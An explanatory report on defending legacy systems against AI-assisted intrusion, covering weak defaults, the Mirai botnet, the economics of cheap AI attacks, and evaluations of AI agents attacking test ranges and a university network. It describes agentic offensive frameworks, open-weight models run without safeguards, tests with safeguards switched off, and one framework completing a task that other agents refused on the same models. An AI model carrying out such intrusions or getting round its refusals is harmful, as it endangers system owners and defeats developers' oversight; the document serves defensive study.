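# Defending legacy systems against AI-assisted intrusion

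## Legacy systems, weak defaults and how ordinary break-ins use them

A legacy system is hardware or software still in use that its maker no longer supports, or that its owner can no longer readily update, monitor or replace. Hospitals, councils, factories and small firms all run some. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, uses a similar definition and says legacy technology is at high risk from attack. According to its 2026 briefing, "risky legacy" systems made up 28% of the UK public sector's IT estate in 2024.

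AI-assisted intrusion means breaking into computer systems with the help of an AI model, usually a large language model, that does some of the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses. Many old or carelessly configured systems have avoided break-ins partly because nobody with the skill to attack them thought it worth the time. AI tools reduce the skill and time needed, so intruders may now exploit weaknesses that owners could once tolerate.

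### The terms, in one small business

A food wholesaler with twenty staff might control its cold store with a PC whose operating system stopped receiving security fixes years ago, and the refrigeration program will not run on a newer one. That PC is a legacy system, and the date the fixes stopped was its end of support. It is also operational technology (OT), the term for computers that control physical equipment such as refrigeration, pumps and turbines. An intruder who reaches OT can spoil stock or stop a water supply, as well as steal data.

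An edge device stands between an organisation's internal network and the internet. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), includes load balancers, firewalls, routers and VPN gateways in this class. A VPN gateway lets staff log in to the office network from home over an encrypted connection. Edge devices must be exposed to the internet to do their job, so old ones are hard to hide. The agencies warn that state-backed intruders use unsupported edge devices to enter networks that are otherwise modern and fully supported.

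The loading-bay camera still has its factory username and password, which are identical on every unit of that model. This is a weak default, an insecure setting that a product ships with or that an owner leaves in place. A login page that an installer opened to the internet "for now" is another. The firm's internet exposure is everything that anyone on the internet can reach, which here means the firewall, the camera and that login page. The cold-store PC is not exposed, but it would be if someone set up remote access so the refrigeration engineer could check temperatures from home. Such access is easy to set up and forget.

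Finally, suppose the firewall's maker announced a bug last spring and released an update that the wholesaler has not installed. The firewall then has a known vulnerability, meaning a publicly catalogued software flaw. Such flaws usually carry a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, and often have a fix available. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) counted nearly 8,000 verified flaws added to the US national database in the preceding twelve months.

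The camera's password is a different kind of weakness from the firewall's bug. The camera is working as its maker designed it, so searching its code for errors would not reveal the problem. The NCSC's paper sorts the openings that attackers use into flaws, features and user error. It puts unchanged default passwords under user error, as something an inexperienced administrator leaves behind. That view was common in January 2016 but had become harder to defend by the end of the year.

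### The course of a break-in

Most intrusions go through a few stages, and different defences help at each. The intruder first finds a system they can reach, so taking systems off the open internet helps. They then get in, perhaps with a guessed or stolen password or through a known vulnerability. Good passwords, prompt patching and multi-factor authentication (MFA, a login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password) help prevent this. Once inside, they often have only the rights of an ordinary account or minor machine, so they look for an administrator's. Strictly limiting what each account may do and separating parts of the network slow them down. Finally, they steal data or disrupt systems, and monitoring and backups limit the damage. The NCSC advises stopping an attack as early as possible, because an established intruder is harder to find and remove.

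An intruder can do all of this without choosing a victim in advance. In what the NCSC calls an untargeted attack, the attacker scans large parts of the internet and breaks into whatever systems turn out to be weak. The agency told every organisation with an internet connection to assume that it would face such attacks. Even then, most of the tools were available off the shelf. Some came from the security industry, where testers use them to check systems for publicly known flaws, and they work equally well for intruders.

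### How a fix travels, and where it stops

An engineer at the maker, an outside researcher or an attacker first finds the software flaw. The maker confirms it and writes a patch. The flaw receives a CVE number and a public description, and the maker releases the patch. The system's owner then has to hear about the patch, find a time when the system can be down, and install it. Only installation protects the system, and the maker does not control that step. Automatic updates shorten the delay between release and installation in products that have them.

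Publishing a flaw helps both attackers and defenders. Before publication, a flaw that only an attacker knows about, called a "zero-day", is scarce and expensive. In 2016 the NCSC put the price of some at hundreds of thousands of pounds. After publication, other people build reusable attacks, sometimes within a few days, that a person of modest skill can use against any machine that still lacks the patch. The "time to exploit" is the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. Since owners cannot install every patch at once, CISA keeps a separate catalogue of the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, so that owners can fix those first.

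An unsupported system misses two steps in this chain. By CISA's definition, a device reaches end of support when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects and no longer patches it. The loss of monitoring gets less attention, but it means that when a researcher reports a flaw in this year's model, nobody at the company has to check whether the nine-year-old model has it too. If it does, no patch follows. Meanwhile, people keep finding and publishing flaws, and others keep turning them into attacks. A flaw discovered after support ends stays open for as long as the device is in use.

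If an owner cannot replace such a device at once, CISA advises installing the last software version that the maker supported. This fixes the flaws known up to that date, but not later ones. Against those, the owner can only add a compensating control, which is a protection around a system that nobody can fix, such as cutting it off from the rest of the network.

AI has sped up the start of the chain, where flaws are found and patches issued. In 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as skilled people used AI tools to find flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months. The wholesaler will have to install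 more firewall updates and schedule more evenings of downtime. The cold-store PC gets no fixes, so its list of publicly known faults will grow to the extent that its old software shares code with newer versions.

A camera that still has its factory password can admit anyone who knows the login, even if the manufacturer still supports the camera and every patch is installed.

### Mirai

In the autumn of 2016, the Mirai botnet showed how far that last problem had spread. A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices under one operator's command, and Mirai's operators used theirs to flood websites with traffic until they failed. Their targets included the journalist Brian Krebs's security site and Dyn, a company that helped run the system that translates website names into network addresses. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the botnet's history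 from seven months of measurements.

Mirai spread crudely, with each infected device trying internet addresses more or less at random. When an address answered on an old type of remote-login service, the device tried ten username and password pairs drawn at random from a list of 62. Many pairs on the list were factory settings for particular makes of camera, video recorder and home router. If a pair worked, the device reported the address and login to a central server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the new device, which then began scanning too. An earlier botnet of the same family used only six usernames and 14 passwords.

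Mirai had 834 devices scanning within its first minute, about 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number then held steady at between 200,000 and 300,000. These figures deserve some trust because of how Antonakakis and colleagues counted. They watched a block of 4.7 million internet addresses and recognised Mirai's probes by a quirk in how the program built them. The probes came from 55 million different addresses over the whole period, but home connections change address often, so the team counted only the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. Their findings about what the devices were are less certain, because they could identify the type or maker in only about a third of the responses they collected. Cameras, video recorders and consumer routers dominated that third.

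By late November 2016, Mirai's source code was public and rival operators were running their own versions. One version added an exploit for a flaw in the remote-management feature of certain home routers. This flaw, rather than passwords, drove infections to their peak of 600,000 at the end of the month, and several European internet providers appeared among the worst-affected networks for the first time. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the attack, and by 10 December the European networks had fallen back down the list.

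The same botnet exploited both kinds of weakness within a few months. The router flaw had a patch and, in Deutsche Telekom's case, a company able to deliver it, and that part of the outbreak shrank in about two weeks. The factory passwords had neither. Restarting a camera cleared the infection but left the password unchanged, so the next scan could infect it again. Mirai did shrink to roughly 100,000 devices by late February 2017, but unevenly, with one Colombian provider's network losing 98.5% of its infections. The study suggests that certain network operators had stepped in. That seems right, since nearly forty thousand Colombian households are unlikely to have each changed the password on a video recorder independently.

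This is also why "user error" is a poor explanation. The study found that some of the world's largest consumer electronics makers lacked the security practices to prevent something like Mirai, and that the mix of infected devices reflected the market shares and design decisions of a few of them. When hundreds of thousands of owners make the same mistake with the same products, the cause is more likely to be the product. Some governments have since passed laws against shared factory passwords.

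Attackers have been able to exploit weak defaults automatically across the whole internet, at almost no cost per victim, for at least ten years. Mirai did this without AI, so any account of what AI changes has to start from that baseline.

### What AI adds to scanners and scripts

Mirai could do only what programmers had written into it. People kept adding to its list of logins, and by early 2017 the study had collected 48 different lists from the various versions, with 371 passwords among them. Someone also had to add the code that exploited the router flaw. When a script of this kind meets something its author did not expect, it gives up and tries the next address. If the wholesaler had changed the camera's password to one not on the list, Mirai would have moved on.

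Software that an AI model directs works in a loop. It passes whatever a system sends back, such as a login page or an error message, to the model as text. The model infers what the system probably is and proposes what to try next. The software carries out the proposal and returns the result, so the model can use a failure to choose the next attempt. For example, if someone left an old handover note containing a password on a server that anyone can reach, a language model can read the note and may propose trying the password on the VPN. A fixed script could use the note only if its author had foreseen that sort of note.

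The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports three signs of an AI-directed attack: fast decisions, rapid reworking of failed requests, and the use of logins that the attacker has only just discovered. (Recent US government notices use "super intelligence" for what British officials call AI.) The NCSC also reports that these tools learn instantly from their failures. The model itself need not change for this to happen, as long as the record of failed attempts stays in its context during the attack.

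The software that runs such a loop is called an agentic offensive framework. It lets an AI model operate security-testing tools in sequence with little human direction. Developers built these frameworks for authorised testing, but intruders misuse them, much as they misused testers' scanners a decade ago. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes one example, in which the operator states a goal in ordinary language and the framework turns it into machine commands that several specialised agents carry out. According to the FBI, this lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. The developer said the tool was for authorised tests and withdrew it in October 2026 after reports of abuse, but copies stayed in circulation, as Mirai's code had.

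That framework contains no AI model of its own and connects to outside ones, including open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run it without the developer's safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own computers can refuse a request or close an account, but nobody can do this when an intruder runs a copy on their own machine. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of such frameworks, combined with cheap and capable open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

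The American and British agencies agree that intruders are still exploiting the same kinds of weaknesses. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that the frameworks change neither intruders' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target, but let them work faster, go after more organisations and try a wider variety of routes into each. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post from November 2026, makes the same case. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses in the attacks the NCSC had seen was new, but that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

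This agreement calls for some caution because the agencies know only about attacks that somebody noticed. Quieter or more inventive uses of AI would be under-represented in what reaches them. The NCSC describes present frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be designed to be stealthier. Still, it judges that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the cases it knows of. That practice includes installing patches, but none are available for the PC that runs the cold store.

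## The economics of attacking many weak targets

The owner of the food wholesaler might justify keeping the old cold-store PC by saying that nobody would bother to attack a firm of twenty people. That has often been a reasonable assumption about attackers who want money. Whether it remains reasonable depends on how much an attack would earn and how much it would cost to carry out, and the firm has only partial control over these amounts.

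### The break-even point

Suppose an attempt on a target costs an attacker c, succeeds with probability p, and brings in a gain g if it succeeds. Attempts then earn p × g on average, so they are profitable only when p × g is more than c, or equivalently when g is more than the break-even gain, c/p. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research bases his account of online crime on the same condition in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016). He includes the work of finding suitable victims and turning access into money in the costs, and averages the gain over all attempts, including failures.

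The numbers below are illustrative, although researchers have measured what real AI attack runs cost on test networks. Baseline controls are the measures every organisation should have, such as patching, secure configuration and strong login checks.

| Attacker and target | Cost per attempt (c) | Chance of success (p) | Break-even gain (c/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person, weak target | $2,000 | 5% | $40,000 |
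| AI tool, weak target | $50 | 5% | $1,000 |
| AI tool, target with baseline controls | $50 | 0.5% | $10,000 |

An intruder who could extract $8,000 from a firm, and who succeeds once in 20 attempts, gets back $400 per attempt on average. If each attempt costs $2,000, the attacker loses $1,600 on average and has no reason to target the firm. If AI cuts the cost to $50, attacking the same firm makes an average profit of $350. Baseline controls that make success ten times rarer would reduce the average return to $40, so the attacker would lose $10 per attempt. That margin is narrow, and the attack would become profitable again if an attempt cost $30 or the firm's data turned out to be worth $12,000. Because AI has made attempts forty times cheaper, the controls offset only part of the attacker's gain.

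*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses a game-theory model to express the same condition as the share of attacks a defender must block. Attacks stop paying once that share reaches 1 − c/g, where c is the cost of an attempt and g is the attacker's gain from a success. For a target worth $10,000, the defender must block 80% of attempts if each costs $2,000, but 99.5% if each costs $50. As attacks get cheaper, a defence that still blocks the same share of them can therefore become inadequate.

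Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call the firms most at risk "trailing-edge organizations". These firms depend on legacy software, have few security staff and install patches late. They are common. In the UK government figures that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor login. This neglect made some sense when there were too few skilled attackers to pursue every weak firm. Most escaped serious harm, and each year without it seemed to justify another small budget. But an owner cannot learn from such a year how far the firm was from being profitable to attack, or whether the break-even point is moving.

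Murphy and Stone argue that the owner shouldn't wait until attacks begin to spend the money, because many firms would then be competing for the same scarce specialists, and large repairs take months or years. Their example is the credit agency Equifax, where an audit had recommended automatic patching and a proper inventory of systems years before the company's 2017 breach. In March 2017, the makers of a web framework that Equifax used announced a serious flaw. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one application in an old part of the network. Intruders got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans.

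The break-even line shows which firms are worth attacking, but a firm's risk also depends on how many attempts it receives. A firm with baseline controls that faces twenty independent attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, has roughly a 10% chance of a break-in, while a much weaker firm that nobody attacks has no chance of one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates attack volume by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, so doubling both would quadruple the attacks. Its simulated scenarios generally show more attacks with AI. They also include the possibility that criminals who used to attack small firms will switch to larger, richer ones, which would somewhat reduce attacks on firms like the wholesaler.

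### Scalable and targeted attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) asked why only a small fraction of the internet's nearly two billion users seemed to come to harm each year, even though many neglected basic precautions. He explained this by dividing attacks according to how their costs grow. Doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, but doubles the cost of a targeted attack, which takes effort for each victim.

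Mass attacks reach far more people than targeted ones. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million messages and earned about $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each person could reach 386 people. Personal attention does raise the success rate, from 16% with generic emails to 72% with tailored ones in one study of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets). But a 4.5-fold improvement cannot make up for reaching almost a million times fewer people. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims worth far more than average and a way to identify them from the outside. By Herley's figure, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so few people are worth the effort and most never face a targeted attack.

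Mirai was a scalable attack partly because devices shared factory passwords. If each camera had shipped with its own random password, the attackers would have had to guess a new one for every device. Herley gives a comparable example from software, where programs load at random places in memory so that attackers cannot simply repeat what worked on the last machine.

AI blurs the distinction between broad attacks and tailored ones by doing some of the work that each victim used to require. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose dog's name would unlock the account. Finding one dog's name is easy, but finding a million would have cost far more than the accounts were worth. A language model can now look for the name in each customer's public posts. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) applies the same reasoning to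 intruders already inside a network, where an agent can study what it finds, identify the valuable parts and tailor its next steps to that victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attackers may no longer have to choose between breadth and depth.

AI-directed attacks are still not quite "scalable", because the AI has to process each new network separately and the cost rises roughly in line with the number of targets. They are targeted attacks at a much lower price. Even at $50, an attack costs vastly more than a spam message, which cost less than a thousandth of a cent in the campaign above, so such attacks are unlikely to reach every household. Small firms and local councils are more exposed, because many that were worth too little to occupy a skilled attacker, and were too varied for a fixed script, may well be worth $50.

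Cheaper attempts also make targets easier to choose. Suppose that one firm in 10,000 would be profitable to attack and that the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. By Herley's formula, the attacker must find an outward sign that is 500 times more common among the profitable firms than among the rest. Signs that good are rare; a positive mammogram, for comparison, is about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it. If attempts become forty times cheaper, the attacker needs only one success in 800, and a sign 12.5 times more common is enough.

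Rare software loses some of its protection in a similar way. In Carlini and colleagues' simple model, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. If AI cuts the cost of finding simple flaws, the refrigeration program on the cold-store PC could become worth examining even though few firms run it.

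### When both sides invest more

Defenders can use AI to look for flaws too. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts in a system with N undiscovered flaws. The two sides search independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker has A × (N − D)/N usable flaws on average.

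If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. The figure rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight each and zero at ten. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first, when the two sides mostly find different flaws, and the defender later, once the defender has found nearly everything the attacker could use.

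Garfinkel and Dafoe did not apply the model to unsupported products, but it extends to them easily. Suppose the maker had fixed two of the ten flaws before support ended, so that D stays at two. As the attacker finds one, then five, then all ten flaws, the number of usable flaws rises from 0.8 to 4 to 8, and the later shift in the defender's favour never happens. That shift depends on what Garfinkel and Dafoe call local defence superiority, which here means that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker once the defender has found it too. This holds for a product whose maker still issues patches, but a flaw on the cold-store PC would remain open even if the owner and every security researcher knew about it.

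The owner can still cut the PC off from the rest of the network, which prevents intruders from using that route to reach any of its flaws, including those nobody has discovered. For an unsupported system, spending on isolation is therefore likely to achieve more than spending on searching for flaws.

The model is a simplification even for supported systems, because it assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, whereas makers change their software constantly. Murphy and Stone make the more practical objection that it describes defenders who respond when attackers invest more. Many small firms will not respond, or will do so only after a break-in.

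### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. His reason, as Martin reported in September 2026, is that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, because autonomous defensive systems are not mature enough to rely on. At that point nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate of patching. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This fits Chismon's view, but the evidence covers only two months.

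Part of the imbalance arises because mistakes can do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a model reports a nonexistent flaw in 10% of attempts, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. A defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a cold store's refrigeration could spoil everything inside. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation in the United States, also judges that near-term advances will probably favour attackers. It adds that no widely accepted way to measure AI's abilities in this area exists, so any estimate of the attackers' advantage is rough.

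People who expect defenders to gain in the end argue first that defenders control their own systems. A software maker can have an AI model examine its code before release, when no attacker has seen it. NCC Group, a security consultancy, adds that defenders can use the most capable commercial models openly, while attackers have to worry about exposing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute takes a similar view in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, which describes using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate the response. A British official gives some practical evidence in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, reporting that government teams are finding vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

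Garfinkel and Dafoe support a version of this view. They expect defence to win decisively if tools become good enough to find most of the flaws in a system faster than developers introduce new ones. Automated tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders because they fix the flaws they find. They call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds, however, that when attackers can use AI to wear down defences, a defender who invests more also gives attackers more reason to invest.

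The argument that AI will help defenders in the long run is convincing for organisations that write and update their own software, but much weaker for owners of legacy systems. Murphy and Stone also expect AI review to help defence eventually, but they note that most of the code now in use was written without it. The main delays come after a fix has been written. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, says makers fixed 96.9% of the flaws it reported within its deadline for publication. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, had a simple fix, and users of ordinary web servers and browsers could upgrade quickly. Owners of industrial control systems that contained the same library had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product, and they never got a fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

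AI could therefore make the newest operating system safer and the cold-store PC less safe. The wholesaler will benefit from better-written software only if it buys that software.

### Costs that AI may not reduce

A break-in does not produce money by itself. Herley observed that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves with stolen bank passwords needed "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on irreversibly. Each mule could be used only once or twice, so mules were scarcer than passwords. Even a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

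Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, avoids much of this difficulty because the victim supplies the money directly. The criminal must still negotiate and launder the money. If that costs k for each successful attack, the break-even gain becomes k + c/p. If k is $3,000, the cheaper attempts in the earlier example lower the break-even gain from $43,000 to $4,000, instead of from $40,000 to $1,000, and even free attempts could not lower it below $3,000. AI may also reduce k, for instance by handling negotiations. Defenders can make a ransom harder to collect by keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach, since a firm that can restore its own files has less reason to pay.

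Detecting the intruder in time lowers p. Mass attacks attract attention, and the NCSC finds today's AI frameworks noisy, so a company with a monitoring team may catch an attack early. The noise doesn't protect the wholesaler, because nobody watches its network at night.

The risk of arrest is another cost, and it could matter more as the others shrink. If each attempt carries a one in 10,000 chance of an arrest that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid, the risk adds $100 to the cost of an attempt. That is minor on top of $2,000 but triples a cost of $50. Murphy and Stone fear that AI will weaken this deterrent. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as the tools they reuse and the hours they work, and an AI agent may leave fewer of these clues. Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods, but not immediately.

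Attackers also compete with each other. When many of them steal the same kind of thing, its price falls, and Herley cites evidence that hijacked PCs had been losing value for this reason. If cheap AI tools bring in thousands of new criminals, the average gain should drop and some should give up. Competition limits criminals' profits more reliably than it limits the damage, because a victim can lose far more than the attacker earns. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, while victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

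Some attackers are not trying to make money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes profit-seekers, who spread their efforts over soft targets, from state attackers preparing to cause disruption, who barely consider cost. Being unprofitable to attack has never protected a water company whose pumps a hostile state wants to stop, and cheaper attacks change that state's decision very little. The company's best protection is to lower the chance that an attempt succeeds.

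## Experiments with AI agents on test networks and equipment

The figures in the wholesaler's example ($50 per attempt and a 5% chance of success) were illustrative. Researchers can measure real costs and success rates by letting AI agents (models together with the software that runs them in a loop) attack a network with its owner's consent. Most of these tests use a cyber range, a simulated network for trying out attacks and defences safely.

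### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

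Each challenge tests one skill, but a break-in takes many steps, and an intruder who gets stuck on one may never reach the next. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time and could not retry would complete all 32 in about 19% of attempts.

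In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, finishing in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

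A newer version finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI results that Shah (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement well, because two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given access. It drew no such conclusion about well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Those omissions matter less for the wholesaler, which has no monitoring team. A real intruder would still need a way into the wholesaler's network, but the login page that the installer left open might provide one.

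### Zero Energy

By May, a model had completed both of the ranges AISI was then using. AISI built harder ones in consultation with the NCSC, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives two main differences from The Last Ones: stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The builders of AISI's earlier ranges had left a weak path for the attacker to find, but in Zero Energy a model had to find a route that the designers had overlooked.

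The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the range has separate corporate, management and research networks. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run protective software. Each model began with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems. AISI told it to take administrative control of the research network's Windows computers and gave it no further guidance.

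Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older one failed every time.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

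GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed. A model with a 78% success rate would still have about a one in 20 chance of solving all twelve. Even at that rate, each success would cost an average of only about $215, assuming the median run is typical. By the break-even formula, c/p, an attack on such a network could then pay if it earned a few hundred dollars. The illustrative break-even figure for an AI tool attacking a much weaker firm was $1,000.

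A real attack would cost more than $215, partly because an intruder must also find a victim, get a first connection and turn the access into money. AISI's conditions helped the models as well:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what public versions of the models will do. An intruder would have to get around them or use another model.
- The protective software ran automatically, and neither a person nor an AI system responded to incidents. In the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, a monitoring team would have had 15 hours to notice something and act.
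- Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly inside the simulation, and the computers lacked recent patches.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, as AISI had intended.

Because of that mistake, the results are better evidence of what the models can do inside a hardened network than of how well its outer defences would hold.

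Other conditions made the test harder than a typical break-in. The range had no real users to trick into giving up a password, and none of the legacy clutter that most organisations accumulate. AISI thinks better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve these results.

AISI also found that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges.

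This comes close to OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cybersecurity capability. A model reaches that threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were at this level, and the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post addressed to all organisations. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol lower, at "High".

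### AI agents and professional testers on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a real network instead of a range, which contains only what its builders put there. It was the computer science network of a large research university, and people were working on it during the tests. The network had about 8,000 machines, mostly Unix-based, along with connected devices, embedded systems and a few Windows computers. It was reasonably well maintained, since the university checked for vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for fixing them.

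The team paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses and asked them to work for at least ten hours. It also tested six existing AI agents and one of its own, called ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands out tasks to other agents, up to eight at once in this study, and a separate module checks their findings before submission. The team ran one version of ARTEMIS on OpenAI's GPT-5 and another on a mixture of models from several companies. Both ran for 16 hours, but only findings from the first ten hours counted.

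Each finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard the flaw was to detect and exploit. Testers who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it received no exploitation points and lost a fifth of what those points would have been worth. Three of the existing agents found nothing, which left fifteen entrants in the ranking. These are six of them:

| Entrant | Place | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
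|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-placed professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The scoring deliberately favoured complex exploits, whereas professional testers, like many intruders, usually look for easy openings first. The same version would also have come second if scored on severity alone, so the emphasis on complexity does not explain its result.

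The mixed-model version was also expensive, at $59 an hour against about $60 for a professional. The GPT-5 version cost only $18 an hour, but it came seventh and nearly half of its findings were invalid. At those rates, each valid finding from ten hours of work cost about $30 from the GPT-5 version, $66 from the mixed-model version and an average of $87 from the professionals. The agents' figures exclude the wages of the researcher who watched them throughout.

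These savings are far smaller than the forty-fold reduction in the wholesaler's example, but the study used models from 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could take over Zero Energy for a median of $168, less than a professional would charge for three hours at $60 an hour.

Two of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked because the website returned a code that normally means success. The site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once. A defender who uses such an agent has to pay somebody to check its findings, whereas an intruder can try the password and move on if it fails.

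The framework used to run a model made a large difference on the university network, where GPT-5 ranked seventh with ARTEMIS, eleventh with OpenAI's Codex and last with CyAgent. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, however, GPT-5 scored almost the same with ARTEMIS (48.6%) as with CyAgent (45.9%). Testing the university network required hours of work on many leads, and Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Challenge scores can therefore understate what a model could do on a large network with better supporting software.

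Anthropic's Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task, but neither version of ARTEMIS did, even though they ran on the same underlying models. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework and its instructions. This result makes AISI's practice of testing with safeguards off look less artificial, although developers may have strengthened their safeguards since 2025.

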